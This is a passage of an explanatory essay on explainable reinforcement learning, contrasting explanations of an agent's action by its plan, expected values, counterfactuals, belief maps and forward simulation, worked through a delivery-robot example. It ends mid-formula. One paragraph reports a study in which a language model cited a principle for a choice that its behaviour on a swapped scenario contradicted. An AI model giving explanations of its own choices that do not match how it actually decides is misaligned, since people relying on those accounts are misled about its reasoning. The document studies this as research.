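# Explaining a Learned Agent's Actions by Its Expected Future or by Its Actual Policy

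## What are the ways to explain an agent's action?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward over time. Researchers have used it to train agents that play Go and video games, steer robots and run communication networks. Most recent agents choose their actions with a neural network, and a person can't read the reasons for a choice from the numbers inside it. Explainable reinforcement learning tries to explain why an agent took one action rather than another in a given situation.

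Explaining an agent's action differs from explaining the output of, say, a program that labels photographs, because an agent's actions partly determine the situations it faces next, while labelling one photograph doesn't affect which photograph follows. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, base their case for a separate field on this dependence between steps. Because of it, a predicted chain of future steps can explain an action by the long-term goal it serves. It is therefore natural to explain an action by pointing to the future, which could mean the course the agent expects to follow, the total reward it expects to collect, or the course it turned down.

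### States, actions, rewards and values

Take a delivery robot at a junction. Every step costs it 1. If it goes right, it always arrives after 10 steps. If it goes left, it comes to a door, which is open with probability 0.7. Through the open door the whole trip takes 5 steps. If the door is shut, the robot turns back, takes the right-hand way after all, and arrives after 14. (The numbers fit a door two steps from the junction: two steps there, two back, then the usual ten.)

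Researchers model such a task as a Markov decision process. A state is the agent's situation at one moment, here the robot's position and what it has seen of the door. An action is something the agent can do in a state, such as going left. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number, which for the robot is −1 per step. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state for each state and action. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include what the robot has seen. Otherwise, when the robot came back from the shut door to the junction, it would be in the same state as before and turn left again.

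A trajectory is one sequence of states, actions and rewards. Going left can produce two of them, one through the door and one back from it. The total reward along a trajectory is its return, −5 or −14 in these two cases. On many tasks the agent counts later rewards for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and with γ = 1, all rewards count equally. A γ below 1 also keeps the total finite on tasks that never end. The robot's trips end, so γ = 1 works. With γ = 0.9, the total penalty would be about 6.5 on the right-hand route and 5.2 on the left, so the robot would make the same choice.

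A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in every situation. The Q-value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the total future reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. Working backwards gives the robot's Q-values. The robot has 3 steps left at the open door and 12 at the shut door, so going left takes 2 + 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 12 = 7.7 steps on average. Q(junction, left) is therefore −7.7, while Q(junction, right) is −10, so an agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value goes left.

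A real agent seldom knows the probabilities and has to estimate Q-values from experience. Q-learning, a standard method, corrects the estimate a little after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α sets the size of the correction. After enough trips, the entry for "left" settles near −7.7, a single number that contains no information about a door.

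### Plans and policies

In ordinary speech the robot's policy might be called its plan, and the literature also uses the two words for overlapping things. LaValle (2020), in *10.1.3 A Plan and Its Execution*, part of his textbook on planning algorithms, ties the difference to whether the effects of actions are predictable. If they are, the agent needs only a list of actions. If nature can interfere, the same plan carried out twice from the same start may lead through different states, so the agent needs a rule that gives an action for each state. In the next section, *Defining a plan* (2020), LaValle calls such a rule a feedback plan and notes that other writers call it a feedback policy, a reactive plan or a conditional plan.

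It is useful to distinguish plans from policies when explaining an action. A plan is a course of future actions that the agent represents or states before carrying it out, such as going left, through the door, and on to the destination. A contingent plan also includes what to do for each thing that may turn up on the way, for example going left, then through the door if it is open and back if it is shut. The policy also gives an action for situations this trip will never produce, such as starting at the far end of the building. The robot's simple plan leaves out turning back, although turning back is counted in the 7.7.

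### Three explanations of one left turn

Suppose someone asks the robot why it went left. It could state its plan, "I will go through the door." It could give the values of the two actions, saying that going left takes 7.7 steps on average and going right takes 10. Or it could give a counterfactual, "Going right would have taken 10 steps." Here, going right is the foil, the alternative action that the robot's choice is compared with.

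These explanations all sound reasonable, but they convey quite different things. The plan describes a single trajectory, which occurs on seven trips in ten. The figure of 7.7 steps averages both trajectories but matches no actual trip, because every trip to the left takes either 5 steps or 14. The counterfactual is exact, since the right-hand route has no door, but it has to be compared with the actual trip. Going right would have taken 5 more steps on a day when the door was open and 4 fewer on a day when it was shut. When the door was shut, the counterfactual is still true but makes the left turn look like a mistake, even though the robot chose equally well on both days.

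### Faithful, predictive, true

People who call an explanation accurate may mean any of three things. It may be faithful, meaning that it reports what produced the action. It may be predictively accurate, meaning that it matches what the agent goes on to do. Or it may be true of the world, in this case of doors, corridors and step counts. Small changes to the robot can make an explanation accurate in one of these senses but not another.

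Suppose the robot compares only the most likely outcome on each side, 5 steps against 10, and ignores the chance that the door is shut. Then "I will go through the door" faithfully explains why it turned left, but as a forecast it is wrong on three trips in ten.

Or suppose the robot turns left out of habit, because its designers trained it to copy another robot, and it has never estimated a cost. An engineer with a floor plan calculates expected costs of 7.7 for left and 10 for right, and offers those figures as the reason. The figures are correct for the building and fit every left turn the robot makes, but they didn't cause any of them. Nobody would notice the mistake until conditions changed. Left has the lower expected cost only while the probability that the door is open is above 4/9 (5p + 14(1 − p) equals 10 at p = 4/9). If that probability falls to 0.3, the expected cost of left rises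 to 11.3. A robot that compares up-to-date costs would switch to the right, while the robot with the habit would keep turning left.

This can happen with ordinary agents too. In *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025) distinguish value-based methods, in which the agent estimates Q-values and takes the action with the highest one, from policy-based methods, which adjust the policy directly in response to reward. An agent trained by a policy-based method can go left at the junction without comparing any Q-values. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) warn of a related problem in systems that learn to explain an agent's actions from explanations people have supplied. The resulting explanations may be plausible but invalid, in which case people's trust in them isn't based on how the agent decides.

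An out-of-date estimate produces the opposite failure. Suppose the robot does compare costs, but it learned them before the staff began locking the door more often. The door is now open only 40% of the time, so the expected cost of going left is 10.4. The explanation "7.7 against 10" still gives the exact numbers behind the robot's choice and still predicts the left turn, but it no longer describes the building correctly.

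Of the three, faithfulness is the hardest to test. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's behavior for a particular input, which is looser than reporting what produced the output. Even with this looser definition, they show that established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Two of these measures apply to explanations that pick out part of the input, such as certain words in a text. Sufficiency keeps only the chosen part and checks whether the model stays confident in its answer. Comprehensiveness deletes the chosen part and checks whether that confidence drops. For example, the robot might take the door to be open if it detects light under it or voices behind it, and today it detects both. An explanation that names only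 the light does well on sufficiency, because the light alone would have sent the robot left, but badly on comprehensiveness, because the voices would have sent it left without the light.

Shanklin and colleagues think the general requirement leaves choices open, above all what the explanation claims about the model, and that these choices have to be made according to the explanation's purpose. They therefore do not conclude that one of the measures must be mistaken. Their analysis covers explanations by input features, but the same point applies to explanations of an agent's actions. "I will go through the door" might mean only that the robot will probably do so. It might also mean that the robot would not have gone left if it had not expected the door to be open, and one could test that by lowering the robot's own estimate below 4/9 and watching which way it turns.

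Other researchers fold faithfulness into prediction. For Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. They put two-way questions to 18 language models, for example whether a patient has heart disease. Five other models then guessed each model's answer to a slightly altered question, with and without its explanation of the original answer. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

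(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Scores ran from 11% to 37%, so the explanations were informative. But 5% to 15% of them led all five guessers to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car run into four men rather than steer it into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it steered the car into the men.

Altering the questions makes this test more informative. Predicting the turn after the door's probability has changed can help distinguish habit from calculation, which predicting one more left turn at the same junction cannot do. An explanation might still match the agent on every variant tried and fail on the next, so a good score is evidence about the agent's process rather than a description of it. Researchers have not settled how such tests relate to faithfulness. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*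 (2026) treats them as a move away from "internal faithfulness" and towards usefulness, whereas *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) cites the view that they measure a special case of faithfulness.

Whether an explanation is true of the world has to be checked separately, and comparing forecasts with outcomes is only part of that check. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue this for models that scientists use to study nature. One can check that the model predicts outcomes well and that the explanation matches the model. Even perfect results on both checks would not show that the model works the way the phenomenon does, because neither tests the phenomenon's inner structure. Suppose the robot has learned that the door is open whenever the hall light is on. Its forecasts are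 excellent, and a faithful explanation of its left turn cites the light, but it would be wrong to conclude that switching on the light opens the door.

### How surveys sort explanations by expected outcomes

Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and sorts them by what they explain and how. He counts 176 works that explain a whole policy, 90 that explain a single action and only 13 that explain a particular sequence of events. To explain a single action, most researchers identify features of the present state that influenced the agent. Another 31 works explain the action by what the agent expects to result from it, a class Saulières calls "Expected Outcomes". He divides this class by what the user sees: a future state (16 works), a reward (10), a sequence of states and actions (5) or a later action (1), with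 a few works under two headings.

The robot's plan would fall under states or sequences, and its comparison of 7.7 with 10 would fall under rewards. Its counterfactual has no separate category. Saulières's sequences category includes a method that shows the agent's actual course beside the one it would have followed, and his rewards category includes comparisons of two actions by each type of reward. The sequences category also includes the belief map, a table the agent learns alongside its Q-values, which records how often it expects to visit each state and action.

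Other surveys classify methods differently, and Saulières states that the field has no agreed scheme. Milani and colleagues group the belief map with reward decomposition, which splits a Q-value into parts for different kinds of reward. They place both in a class for explanations that draw on the training process or on components of the decision process. Cheng and colleagues sort methods by features, states, training data and models, and have no class for expected outcomes. Their "state-level" methods identify the moments in a trajectory that mattered most to the final reward, not the states an agent expects to reach.

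None of these headings sorts explanations by faithfulness. Two methods under "reward" could differ completely in faithfulness if one shows the Q-values the agent uses to pick its action and the other shows estimates trained separately afterwards. Published comparisons give limited help in choosing between methods, because only 55 of the 238 papers that Saulières counts as explainable reinforcement learning proper compare their explanations with those of another method.

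## Can a plan explain an action if the agent may revise it?

A plan can faithfully explain an action even if it wrongly predicts what the agent will do next. Suppose the delivery robot turns left, planning to go through the door, but finds it shut and comes back. If the plan produced the left turn, it explains the turn, even though the robot dropped the plan two steps later. But the explanation may be incomplete, because a plan can leave out what made the action sensible, which here is the possibility of turning back.

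### The reason an agent had when it acted

People usually explain deliberate acts by the person's reasons. In *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, Malle, Knobe and Nelson say that a person's reasons are the beliefs and desires that figured in their decision to act. A reason must therefore be something the person had in mind. It makes no sense to say that Anne invited Ben to dinner because he had helped paint her room, but that she didn't know he had helped. So later events can't change why Anne invited him. If she finds out next week that Ben's brother did the painting, she still invited Ben because she believed he had helped. Likewise, the robot turned left to get through the door, regardless of what it found when it got there.

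Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, want learned agents to give explanations of this kind. They cite Malle's estimate that about 70% of everyday explanations refer to what someone intended. Most methods at the time left out what the agent expected an action to achieve. This matters most when the benefit comes much later. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, describe a planning program for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. Conditions that afternoon don't explain the reversal, because its purpose was to prepare for the evening peak, when the load would be too heavy to reconfigure the network.

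An agent's aim is only part of its reason for acting. In five of Malle and colleagues' six studies, people explaining their own acts cited beliefs more often than desires, and in the other they cited both about equally often. In the first study, 139 students recalled the last time they had explained something they did and something another person did. They gave an average of 0.90 beliefs and 0.56 desires for their own deliberate acts, and 0.32 beliefs and 0.74 desires for other people's. Malle and colleagues suggest that observers find beliefs harder to infer because beliefs often depend on details of the person's situation. A robot that mentions only its destination gives a reason an observer could have guessed. A belief such as "the door is usually open" is harder to guess and closer to what a person in the robot's place would say.

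All this assumes that the robot did act on its plan and not, say, out of habit.

### Plans as commitments

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman argues that a plan is useful even if the agent can change it at any moment. Deliberation takes time, he says, so people settle some questions in advance, and they and others can then arrange things around the decision. This only works if they don't keep reopening the decision. Bratman therefore treats an intention as a commitment that a person normally keeps without reconsidering but may revise if things change.

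Someone on the way to a play who learns that there is no performance tonight has to reconsider, because they can't rationally go on intending to see it tonight. Learning that the play is better than expected gives them no reason to reconsider. Other discoveries fall in between, such as that the tickets cost more than expected or that a string quartet is playing nearby. Reconsidering might then change the plan, but it also takes time and may upset other arrangements. Bratman concludes that it can be reasonable to carry out a plan that one would have dropped after reconsidering it.

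The robot can get into this position too. Suppose it is one step short of the door when it learns that the door is open only 20% of the time. Going on takes 1 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 12 = 11.2 steps on average, and turning back takes 11. If redoing the calculation takes as long as one step, the robot does better to keep to its plan without checking, because checking would save at most 0.2 steps. The plan it made at the junction can then explain its next step toward the door, but the up-to-date values can't, because they favor turning back.

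Bratman is arguing against the philosopher Donald Davidson, who compared an intention to an "interim report" on what seems best given what one now knows. For Davidson, there is no general reason to act on an intention once that judgment turns out to be wrong. Which view fits an artificial agent depends partly on its design. An agent that recalculates its plan before every step produces only interim reports, each of which explains a single action.

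*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) outlines an agent that keeps its commitments. A filter discards options that conflict with the current plan, unless they meet preset conditions that make the agent reconsider. If these conditions are too easy to meet, the plan saves no deliberation, and if they are too strict, the agent ignores important changes. *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* (Cariani) adds that reconsidering a plan is separate from revising it. Someone with tickets for a Broadway musical may reconsider when a favorite artist announces a concert back home, but still go to the musical. In an agent that filters options this way, one plan can explain a long series of actions, including some that the agent would no longer choose if it started afresh.

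### What a stated plan tells a listener, and what it hides

People also use statements of intention to predict what someone will do. Malle and Knobe (2001), in *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, asked 109 college students to fill in missing verbs. In a sentence about Sheila going to a particular restaurant, where "you can find her", 96% chose "intended", "decided" or "planned" over "wanted" or "hoped". Only 7% chose an intention verb for Sarah, who would "perhaps" go to a Thai restaurant or almost any other Asian one. Malle and Knobe add that announcing an intention puts the speaker's credibility at stake, although being committed to an action is not the same as promising it to anyone.

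So if the robot announces "I will go through the door", a colleague may go and wait on the other side, and will wait in vain if the door is shut. Hedging the announcement might help. In another test, 80% of students chose an intention verb for a teacher who spoke "seriously" of returning papers the next day, but only 47% did so for a teacher who wasn't sure it would work. The students were choosing words for human speakers, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to robots.

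Hedging does nothing about the other weakness of a stated plan, which is that a single course hides the conditions that made it worth starting. Suppose the robot can't turn back. If the door is shut, it has to wait 17 steps for someone to open it, and the whole trip takes 22. Going left then costs

0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 22 = 10.1

steps on average. The right-hand route takes 10, so the robot goes right. The door is as likely to be open as before, and the course through it is just as short. Only the robot's options at a shut door have changed. When it can turn back, going left costs 7.7 steps on average, so that option saves 2.4 steps a trip and makes the left turn worthwhile.

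Someone who has heard only "I will go through the door" would expect the robot to go left whether or not it can turn back. The robot's contingent plan corrects that expectation because it includes turning back. The shorter explanation is enough when the action would be the best choice even for an agent that had to stick to the course described. For example, if the door were open 75% of the time, going left would take 9.25 steps on average even for a robot that had to wait.

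A contingent plan can't cover everything. Bratman and colleagues point out that agents don't know enough about the future for highly detailed plans to be worth making. A robot that listed its response to every possible obstacle would also make the one response that mattered hard to find. An explanation needs only the parts of the plan without which the agent would have acted differently.

### Why agents revise their plans

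How much a revision counts against the original explanation depends on what caused the revision. When the robot finds the door shut and turns back, it abandons its simple plan, "I will go through the door", but follows its contingent plan exactly, because that plan allowed for a shut door. The contingent plan still explains the left turn and was a good forecast from the start. The simple plan was right seven times in ten, and the robot could have given those odds at the junction. If the robot had turned back because of an obstacle missing from its model, such as a flooded corridor, the plan would still explain the left turn, but the robot could not have known how often its forecast would fail.

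An agent may also change its plan without observing anything new, by calculating for longer. Suppose the robot has time to compare only its two usual routes before it has to move. After one step to the left, it finds a side passage on its map that leads to the destination in 3 more steps, while the route through the door needs at least 4. The plan to use the door was still its reason for turning left, but the plan was reliable as a forecast only if the robot stopped looking for better routes. A listener who knows that the robot keeps calculating should expect the plan to change but can't predict how. Fox and colleagues suggest that users may want to know whether ten more minutes of planning would give a significantly better plan. The answer would also help a listener judge how long the present plan is likely to last.

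Someone may give the robot a new destination halfway through a trip, or its designers may retrain it overnight. The old plan still explains what the robot did while following it, and it was a good forecast for as long as the goal and the policy stayed the same. But if a retrained robot uses its present policy to explain yesterday's left turn, it may give a reason it didn't have yesterday. To explain the turn correctly, it needs a record of the old plan or a copy of the old policy.

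The robot may also have no reason of its own for such a change. In *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, Makowski (2016) points out that people sometimes abandon intentions without reconsidering them, especially in unstable surroundings. Retraining can likewise make an agent abandon a plan without reconsidering it. Malle and colleagues distinguish a person's reasons from the background factors that gave rise to them, such as upbringing, and retraining is such a factor. "My designers retrained me" explains why the robot's plans changed, but the robot didn't weigh that fact when choosing its new route.

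### When an agent's preferences reverse

An agent can abandon a plan even when it has observed nothing unexpected, found no better option and kept the same goal. Suppose an agent counts present rewards in full and all future rewards at half their value, and it can have a reward of 6 on day 1 or 10 on day 2. On day 0 the rewards count as 3 and 5, so the agent plans to wait for the 10. On day 1 the 6 counts in full while the 10 still counts as 5, so the agent takes the 6. Economists call this weighting present bias, and Robert Strotz analyzed such reversals in the 1950s.

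Ordinary discounting by a factor γ doesn't have this effect, because the choice depends on whether 6 is more than 10γ, both on day 0 and on day 1. With γ = 0.5, the agent plans on day 0 to take the 6, which is then worth 3 to it against 2.5 for the 10, and it takes the 6 on day 1.

A naive agent with present bias doesn't foresee the reversal, and its mistaken plan can guide what it does before then. Suppose it has to pay 4 on day 0 to get the choice between the two rewards. Because it expects to wait for the 10, it values the deal at 5 − 4 = 1 and pays. Its plan to wait is a faithful explanation of the payment but is always wrong as a forecast. An agent that foresees the reversal knows it will take the 6, so it values the deal at 3 − 4 = −1 and doesn't pay.

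If the choice were free, the agent with foresight would plan to take the 6. It would prefer to make the 6 unavailable, and on day 0 it would give up as much as 2 to do so, the difference between 5 and 3. Strotz considered both binding oneself in advance and planning only what one will carry out.

The robot's ability to change course saves it 2.4 steps a trip and makes the left turn worthwhile. For the agent with present bias, the same ability leaves it 2 worse off by its own day-0 valuation and turns a good deal into a bad one. Explaining an action by a single plan can therefore make the action look more or less sensible than it was.

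### Replacing a plan and explaining the change

*The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati, 2014) compares three ways to replace a plan that no longer works. The agent can plan again from scratch. It can look for the new plan that differs least from the old one, which leaves less to check and less to explain to a human supervisor. Or it can try to respect commitments, with a penalty whenever the new plan drops a part of the old one that others relied on.

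A revised plan can stay close to the original and still break commitments to others. Talamadupula and colleagues compared three ways of replanning in a simulated warehouse where forklifts and other vehicles carry packages to packers. Packages sometimes fall off, and vehicles break down. Across 48 problems with up to 12 packages, restarting was faster by orders of magnitude. The least-change method kept the most original actions but generally broke the most commitments, such as deliveries to a packer. An action that the agent has to drop may be the one others were counting on, and an action it keeps may no longer have the same effect. The evidence comes from one planner in one artificial setting, where every broken commitment carried the same penalty.

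An agent that changes its plan may also have to explain why it needed a new one. Fox and colleagues include "Why do I need to replan at this point?" among the questions that a planning system should be able to answer. They propose answering with the condition the plan depended on that no longer holds. To find it, a monitoring program collects the facts that the planned actions require and watches for changes. In their example, an underwater vehicle on an inspection mission discovers at time 215 that two points on its route are not connected. It isn't due to travel between them until time 401, but the monitor can already identify which step will fail and why.

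Users may also ask why the agent has *not* changed its plan. If an unexpected current slows the vehicle but the plan can still work, the answer should show why it can. Fox and colleagues offer only a direction for research on this question.

An explanation of a revised plan can include both the original intention and what changed it. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that is about to change lanes when another car cuts in. Asked why it stopped, the car would answer that it had intended to change lanes and stay safe, had believed it could do both, and had put safety first when it detected the other car. Montese hopes to generate such answers, but the work is still in progress. The method infers a car's intentions from its observed behavior, so an explanation could fit everything the car did and still not be faithful.

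The underwater vehicle can report the failed condition because its planner uses an explicit list of what each action requires. A neural network trained by trial and error comes with no such list. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, a 2026 overview by Baier, Keane and colleagues, still lists how to explain an agent's change of plan or policy as an open question.

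## Can we recover what a trained agent expects to happen?

An agent trained by Q-learning has no written plan. When the delivery robot turns left, it only looks up two numbers and picks the higher, −7.7 over −10. But the robot learned the value −7.7 over many trips past the door, so we might hope to work backwards from the number to the course of events behind it.

Yau and colleagues proved that no general method can recover a trained agent's expectations from its Q-values alone, and they proposed that agents record what they expect while they learn. Other researchers run the trained policy forward, train a separate model to forecast what will happen, or infer the agent's goal from its behavior. If what the agent has learned about its environment is accurate, these methods should largely agree. If it isn't, they can give different answers, and an accurate forecast of what will happen may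 not explain the agent's actions well.

### What a Q-value leaves open

The proof uses a small chain of decisions in which two different courses of action have the same value. The same can happen with the robot. Suppose it enters a hall with an east corridor and a west corridor, each of which leads to the destination in 6 steps. Both corridors have a Q-value of −6, and the step into the hall has a Q-value of −7. If one robot always takes the east corridor and another always takes the west, their tables are identical even though their routes differ. An explainer given only the table gives the same answer for both robots, so it is wrong about at least one of them. The table doesn't include whatever decides between the corridors, such as a rule to take the first action on the list when values are tied.

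Even without a tie, many different sequences of events can produce the same number. A route that took 7 steps on three days in ten and 8 steps on the other seven would average 7.7, just as going left does. Someone who knows the building can tell which of these produced the robot's −7.7, but not from the number alone.

### Recording expectations during training

As a remedy, Yau and colleagues propose belief maps, which are tables of expected visits that an agent learns alongside its Q-values. Each pair of state s and action a has its own table H(s, a), with an entry for every state and action that might follow. The discount factor γ makes later visits count for less.

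With γ = 1, the map for the robot's left turn has an entry of 1 for each of the 2 steps to the door, 0.7 for each of the 3 steps beyond the open door, and 0.3 for each of the 12 steps that follow a shut door. All other entries are 0. So the map includes the way back from the shut door, which the robot's simple plan left out.

The agent updates both tables after every step, in the same way:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a\*) − Q(s, a)]

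H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a\*) − H(s, a)]

Here a\* is the action with the highest Q-value in the new state s′, so the first line is ordinary Q-learning. In the second line, 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 at the present state and action and 0 everywhere else. This line updates the belief map in the same way, but adds the visit just made instead of the reward just received. Both updates also add a discounted estimate for the next state.

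The map is consistent with the Q-value if multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding up the results gives that Q-value:

Q(s, a) = Σ H(s, a)[s″, a″] × R(s″, a″)

The sum runs over all later states s″ and actions a″, and R is the reward for each. The entries in the robot's map add up to 7.7 steps, so a reward of −1 per step gives −7.7.

Yau and colleagues prove by induction that the two tables always agree in this way. At the start, every entry in both tables is zero, so both sides of the equation are zero. Suppose the equation holds for all states and actions, and the agent takes one more step. The new map for (s, a) is 1 − α times the old map, plus α times the sum of the current visit and the discounted map for (s′, a\*). Multiplying by the rewards turns the first part into (1 − α) Q(s, a) and the second into α [r + γ Q(s′, a\*)], which add up to the new Q-value. The equation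 therefore holds after every step, even early in training, when the Q-values are still badly wrong.

The argument holds only if each state and action has a fixed reward, because otherwise the r in the update could differ from the R in the sum. In blackjack the same move may win or lose, so Yau and colleagues added separate end states for winning, losing, drawing and going bust, each with its own reward.

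A map can pass the consistency check and still be wrong. In the hall with two corridors, a map through the east corridor and a map through the west corridor both give −7. The map is tied to the agent because the same steps, in the same order and with the same choice of a\*, produced both the map and the value.

The proof no longer works for a deep neural network, because it assumes that an update changes one entry by exactly the prescribed amount and leaves the rest alone. A network's outputs all depend on shared weights, so a correction for one state also shifts the outputs for others. Training also starts from random weights rather than from zeros. The outputs for values and for maps can then become inconsistent, because each has its own errors.

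A reviewer of Yau and colleagues' paper pointed out that the size of belief maps is also a limit. An agent with 100 states and 4 actions needs 400 Q-values, but its belief maps have 400 × 400 = 160,000 entries.

### An older use for the same table

Another reviewer asked how belief maps relate to the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. Yau and colleagues agreed that the two are closely related. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) defines the successor representation as the expected discounted number of visits to each state after a given action, and multiplies these visits by the rewards to get the Q-value. *SR-Reward* (2025) counts visits to state-action pairs instead, and under that definition the successor representation is the same quantity as the belief map.

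According to *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026), Dayan's original purpose was to estimate new values quickly when the rewards change. He wasn't trying to explain an agent's actions. Suppose the building starts charging the robot 4 each time it passes through the door. The robot expects to pass through the door 0.7 times after turning left, so it can work out, without making another trip, that the cost of turning left rises by 2.8, to 10.5, and that turning right is now better.

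An agent that calculates its Q-values this way uses its expected visits to decide what to do, whereas the agents of Yau and colleagues choose by the Q-value alone. Deleting their belief maps would not change their behavior. The maps explain an action only indirectly, by breaking down the Q-value that produced it.

*SR-Reward* notes that the full table is too big to compute for large tasks, so researchers instead keep expected totals of a limited number of features. A network can learn these features, but features that are good for predicting rewards may not mean anything to a person. A map built from them may therefore be much harder to read than one that lists corridors and doors.

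### Blackjack, a balancing pole and a taxi

Yau and colleagues tried their method on three standard tasks. In blackjack, the player draws cards to get as close to 21 as possible without going over, and can see one of the dealer's cards. The belief maps showed which totals the agent expected to reach, and showed the dealer's visible card staying the same throughout, a rule the agent had learned from experience. In the taxi task, a car on a small grid fetches a passenger and drives to a destination, and the maps traced its route. Subtracting the map for one action from the map for another showed how the two expected routes differed.

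The third task is cart-pole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top. The maps from a neural network were fuzzier than those from a table, and Yau and colleagues suspected that a low learning rate or unrepresentative training experience was the cause. A reviewer wondered whether one could conclude anything from such maps except that the agent was doing something reasonable.

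The same reviewer was puzzled that squares shared by two taxi routes didn't cancel out when one route's map was subtracted from the other's. This happens because a belief map discounts later visits, so each entry combines how likely a visit is with how soon it will come. With γ = 0.9, a certain visit two steps ahead counts as 0.81 and a certain visit five steps ahead as 0.59. An entry of 0.59 may therefore mean that the taxi is sure to be there in five steps, or that it has a 73% chance of being there in two.

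The most informative experiment used a blackjack agent that Yau and colleagues had deliberately trained badly. Many agents learn by repeatedly going through a store of past experience called a replay buffer. This agent's buffer was small and biased, which led it to expect that taking a card on 15 always brings the total to 20. Its belief map showed that expectation, but running the agent in the real game produced a range of results. In an ordinary game, if the player has 15 without an ace, one card in 13 brings the total to 20 and seven in 13 take it over 21.

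The belief map explains the agent's choice faithfully here, though it forecasts the game very badly. The agent took a card because the value it assigned to doing so was based on a 20. The simulation forecasts the game correctly, but the odds it gives played no part in the choice. A developer who saw only the simulation would learn that the agent plays badly but would miss the faulty training data that the map points to.

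### Why not run the policy forward?

Forward simulation is the obvious alternative, and one reviewer called it "a pretty easy thing to do". Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, describe how an agent could explain itself this way. The method needs the policy and a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state. If no such model exists, another program can learn one from data. Starting from the present state, the simulator looks up the policy's action, asks the model for the next state, and repeats this for a set number of steps. Classifiers then translate the states into terms a user knows, such as being next to a forest or in a trap, and a template turns the result into sentences about what the agent will mostly do and what it will run into. (The method can also simulate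 a course that the user would have preferred.)

When the outcome of an action is uncertain, van der Waa and colleagues suggest either taking the most probable next state at each step or modeling all the alternatives. The first option gives the robot's simple plan of going straight through the door, and leaves out the 30% of trips on which it has to turn back. It also may not give the most probable path. Suppose an action leads to a lobby with probability 0.4, and to a staircase or a yard with probability 0.3 each. The lobby has four equally likely continuations, while the staircase has only one. Taking the most probable step each time gives a path through the lobby with probability 0.1, although the path up the staircase has probability 0.3.

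A learned model adds its own errors, which accumulate over time. If it predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it predicts all of 20 steps correctly only 36% of the time.

None of this shows that a belief map is better. The reviewer argued that the map adds nothing to a simulation unless the agent's expectations differ from what really happens. Yau and colleagues answered with the badly trained blackjack agent, whose expectations do differ. The reviewer liked the example but replied that it only showed such cases could be engineered, and asked for evidence from realistic settings. The meta-review, which sums up the reviewers' verdict, also objected that the method assumes a mismatch between the agent's model and the true environment, and that the paper neither said so at the outset nor showed that the mismatch occurs in practice.

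A simulation could also have uncovered the blackjack agent's mistake. Someone with access to the replay buffer could fit a transition model to it and run the policy in that model instead of the real game. In the model, too, drawing a card on 15 would always lead to 20. This works as long as the data behind the Q-values are still available and the Q-values are up to date with those data. It would fail for the robot with out-of-date costs if the robot had deleted its records of the earlier trips. A model fitted to recent trips would miss the odds behind the −7.7, although a belief map kept alongside the Q-values would still contain them.

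The reviewers also questioned how much the impossibility proof establishes. Yau and colleagues write in their abstract that general methods for explaining intended outcomes after training "are impossible in traditional reinforcement learning". One reviewer objected that a single counterexample shows only that recovery sometimes fails. Yau and colleagues accepted that recovery can sometimes succeed, but they claim that no explainer is right about every agent. For any particular agent, there is a trivial explainer, written for that agent alone, that describes exactly what it does.

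The claim also depends on what information the explainer has. An explainer that has only the Q-values can't determine which corridor the robot will take, but one that has the policy, including its tie-breaking rule, and a plan of the building can simulate the robot and find that it goes east. The theorem therefore rules out recovering the agent's expectations from the Q-values alone, but it doesn't rule out recovering them by simulation.

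A reviewer also questioned the evidence that the maps show intent, and suggested either building an agent whose intent is known beforehand or using the maps to change what an agent does. The blackjack agent comes close to the first test, because its designers knew what was in the buffer. For the second test, editing the map wouldn't work, because the agent doesn't use the map to choose its actions. One would have to change the training data, for example by adding hands in which taking a card on 15 leads to a bust, and see whether the map and the agent's choice change together.

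### Forecasting outcomes step by step

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that estimates the probability of an event that matters to the user, such as refueling, at each future step. The aim is to keep both the alternatives that a most likely course leaves out and the timing that a belief map blurs.

The general notion is the expected future outcome. Let o be any function that assigns a number to each step the agent might take. The expected future outcome h steps after action a in state s is then

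Oₕ(s, a) = the expected value of o at step h, if the agent starts with a in s and then follows its policy.

If o is 1 when the event occurs and 0 when it doesn't, Oₕ is the probability of the event at step h. If o is the reward, the outcomes add up to the Q-value:

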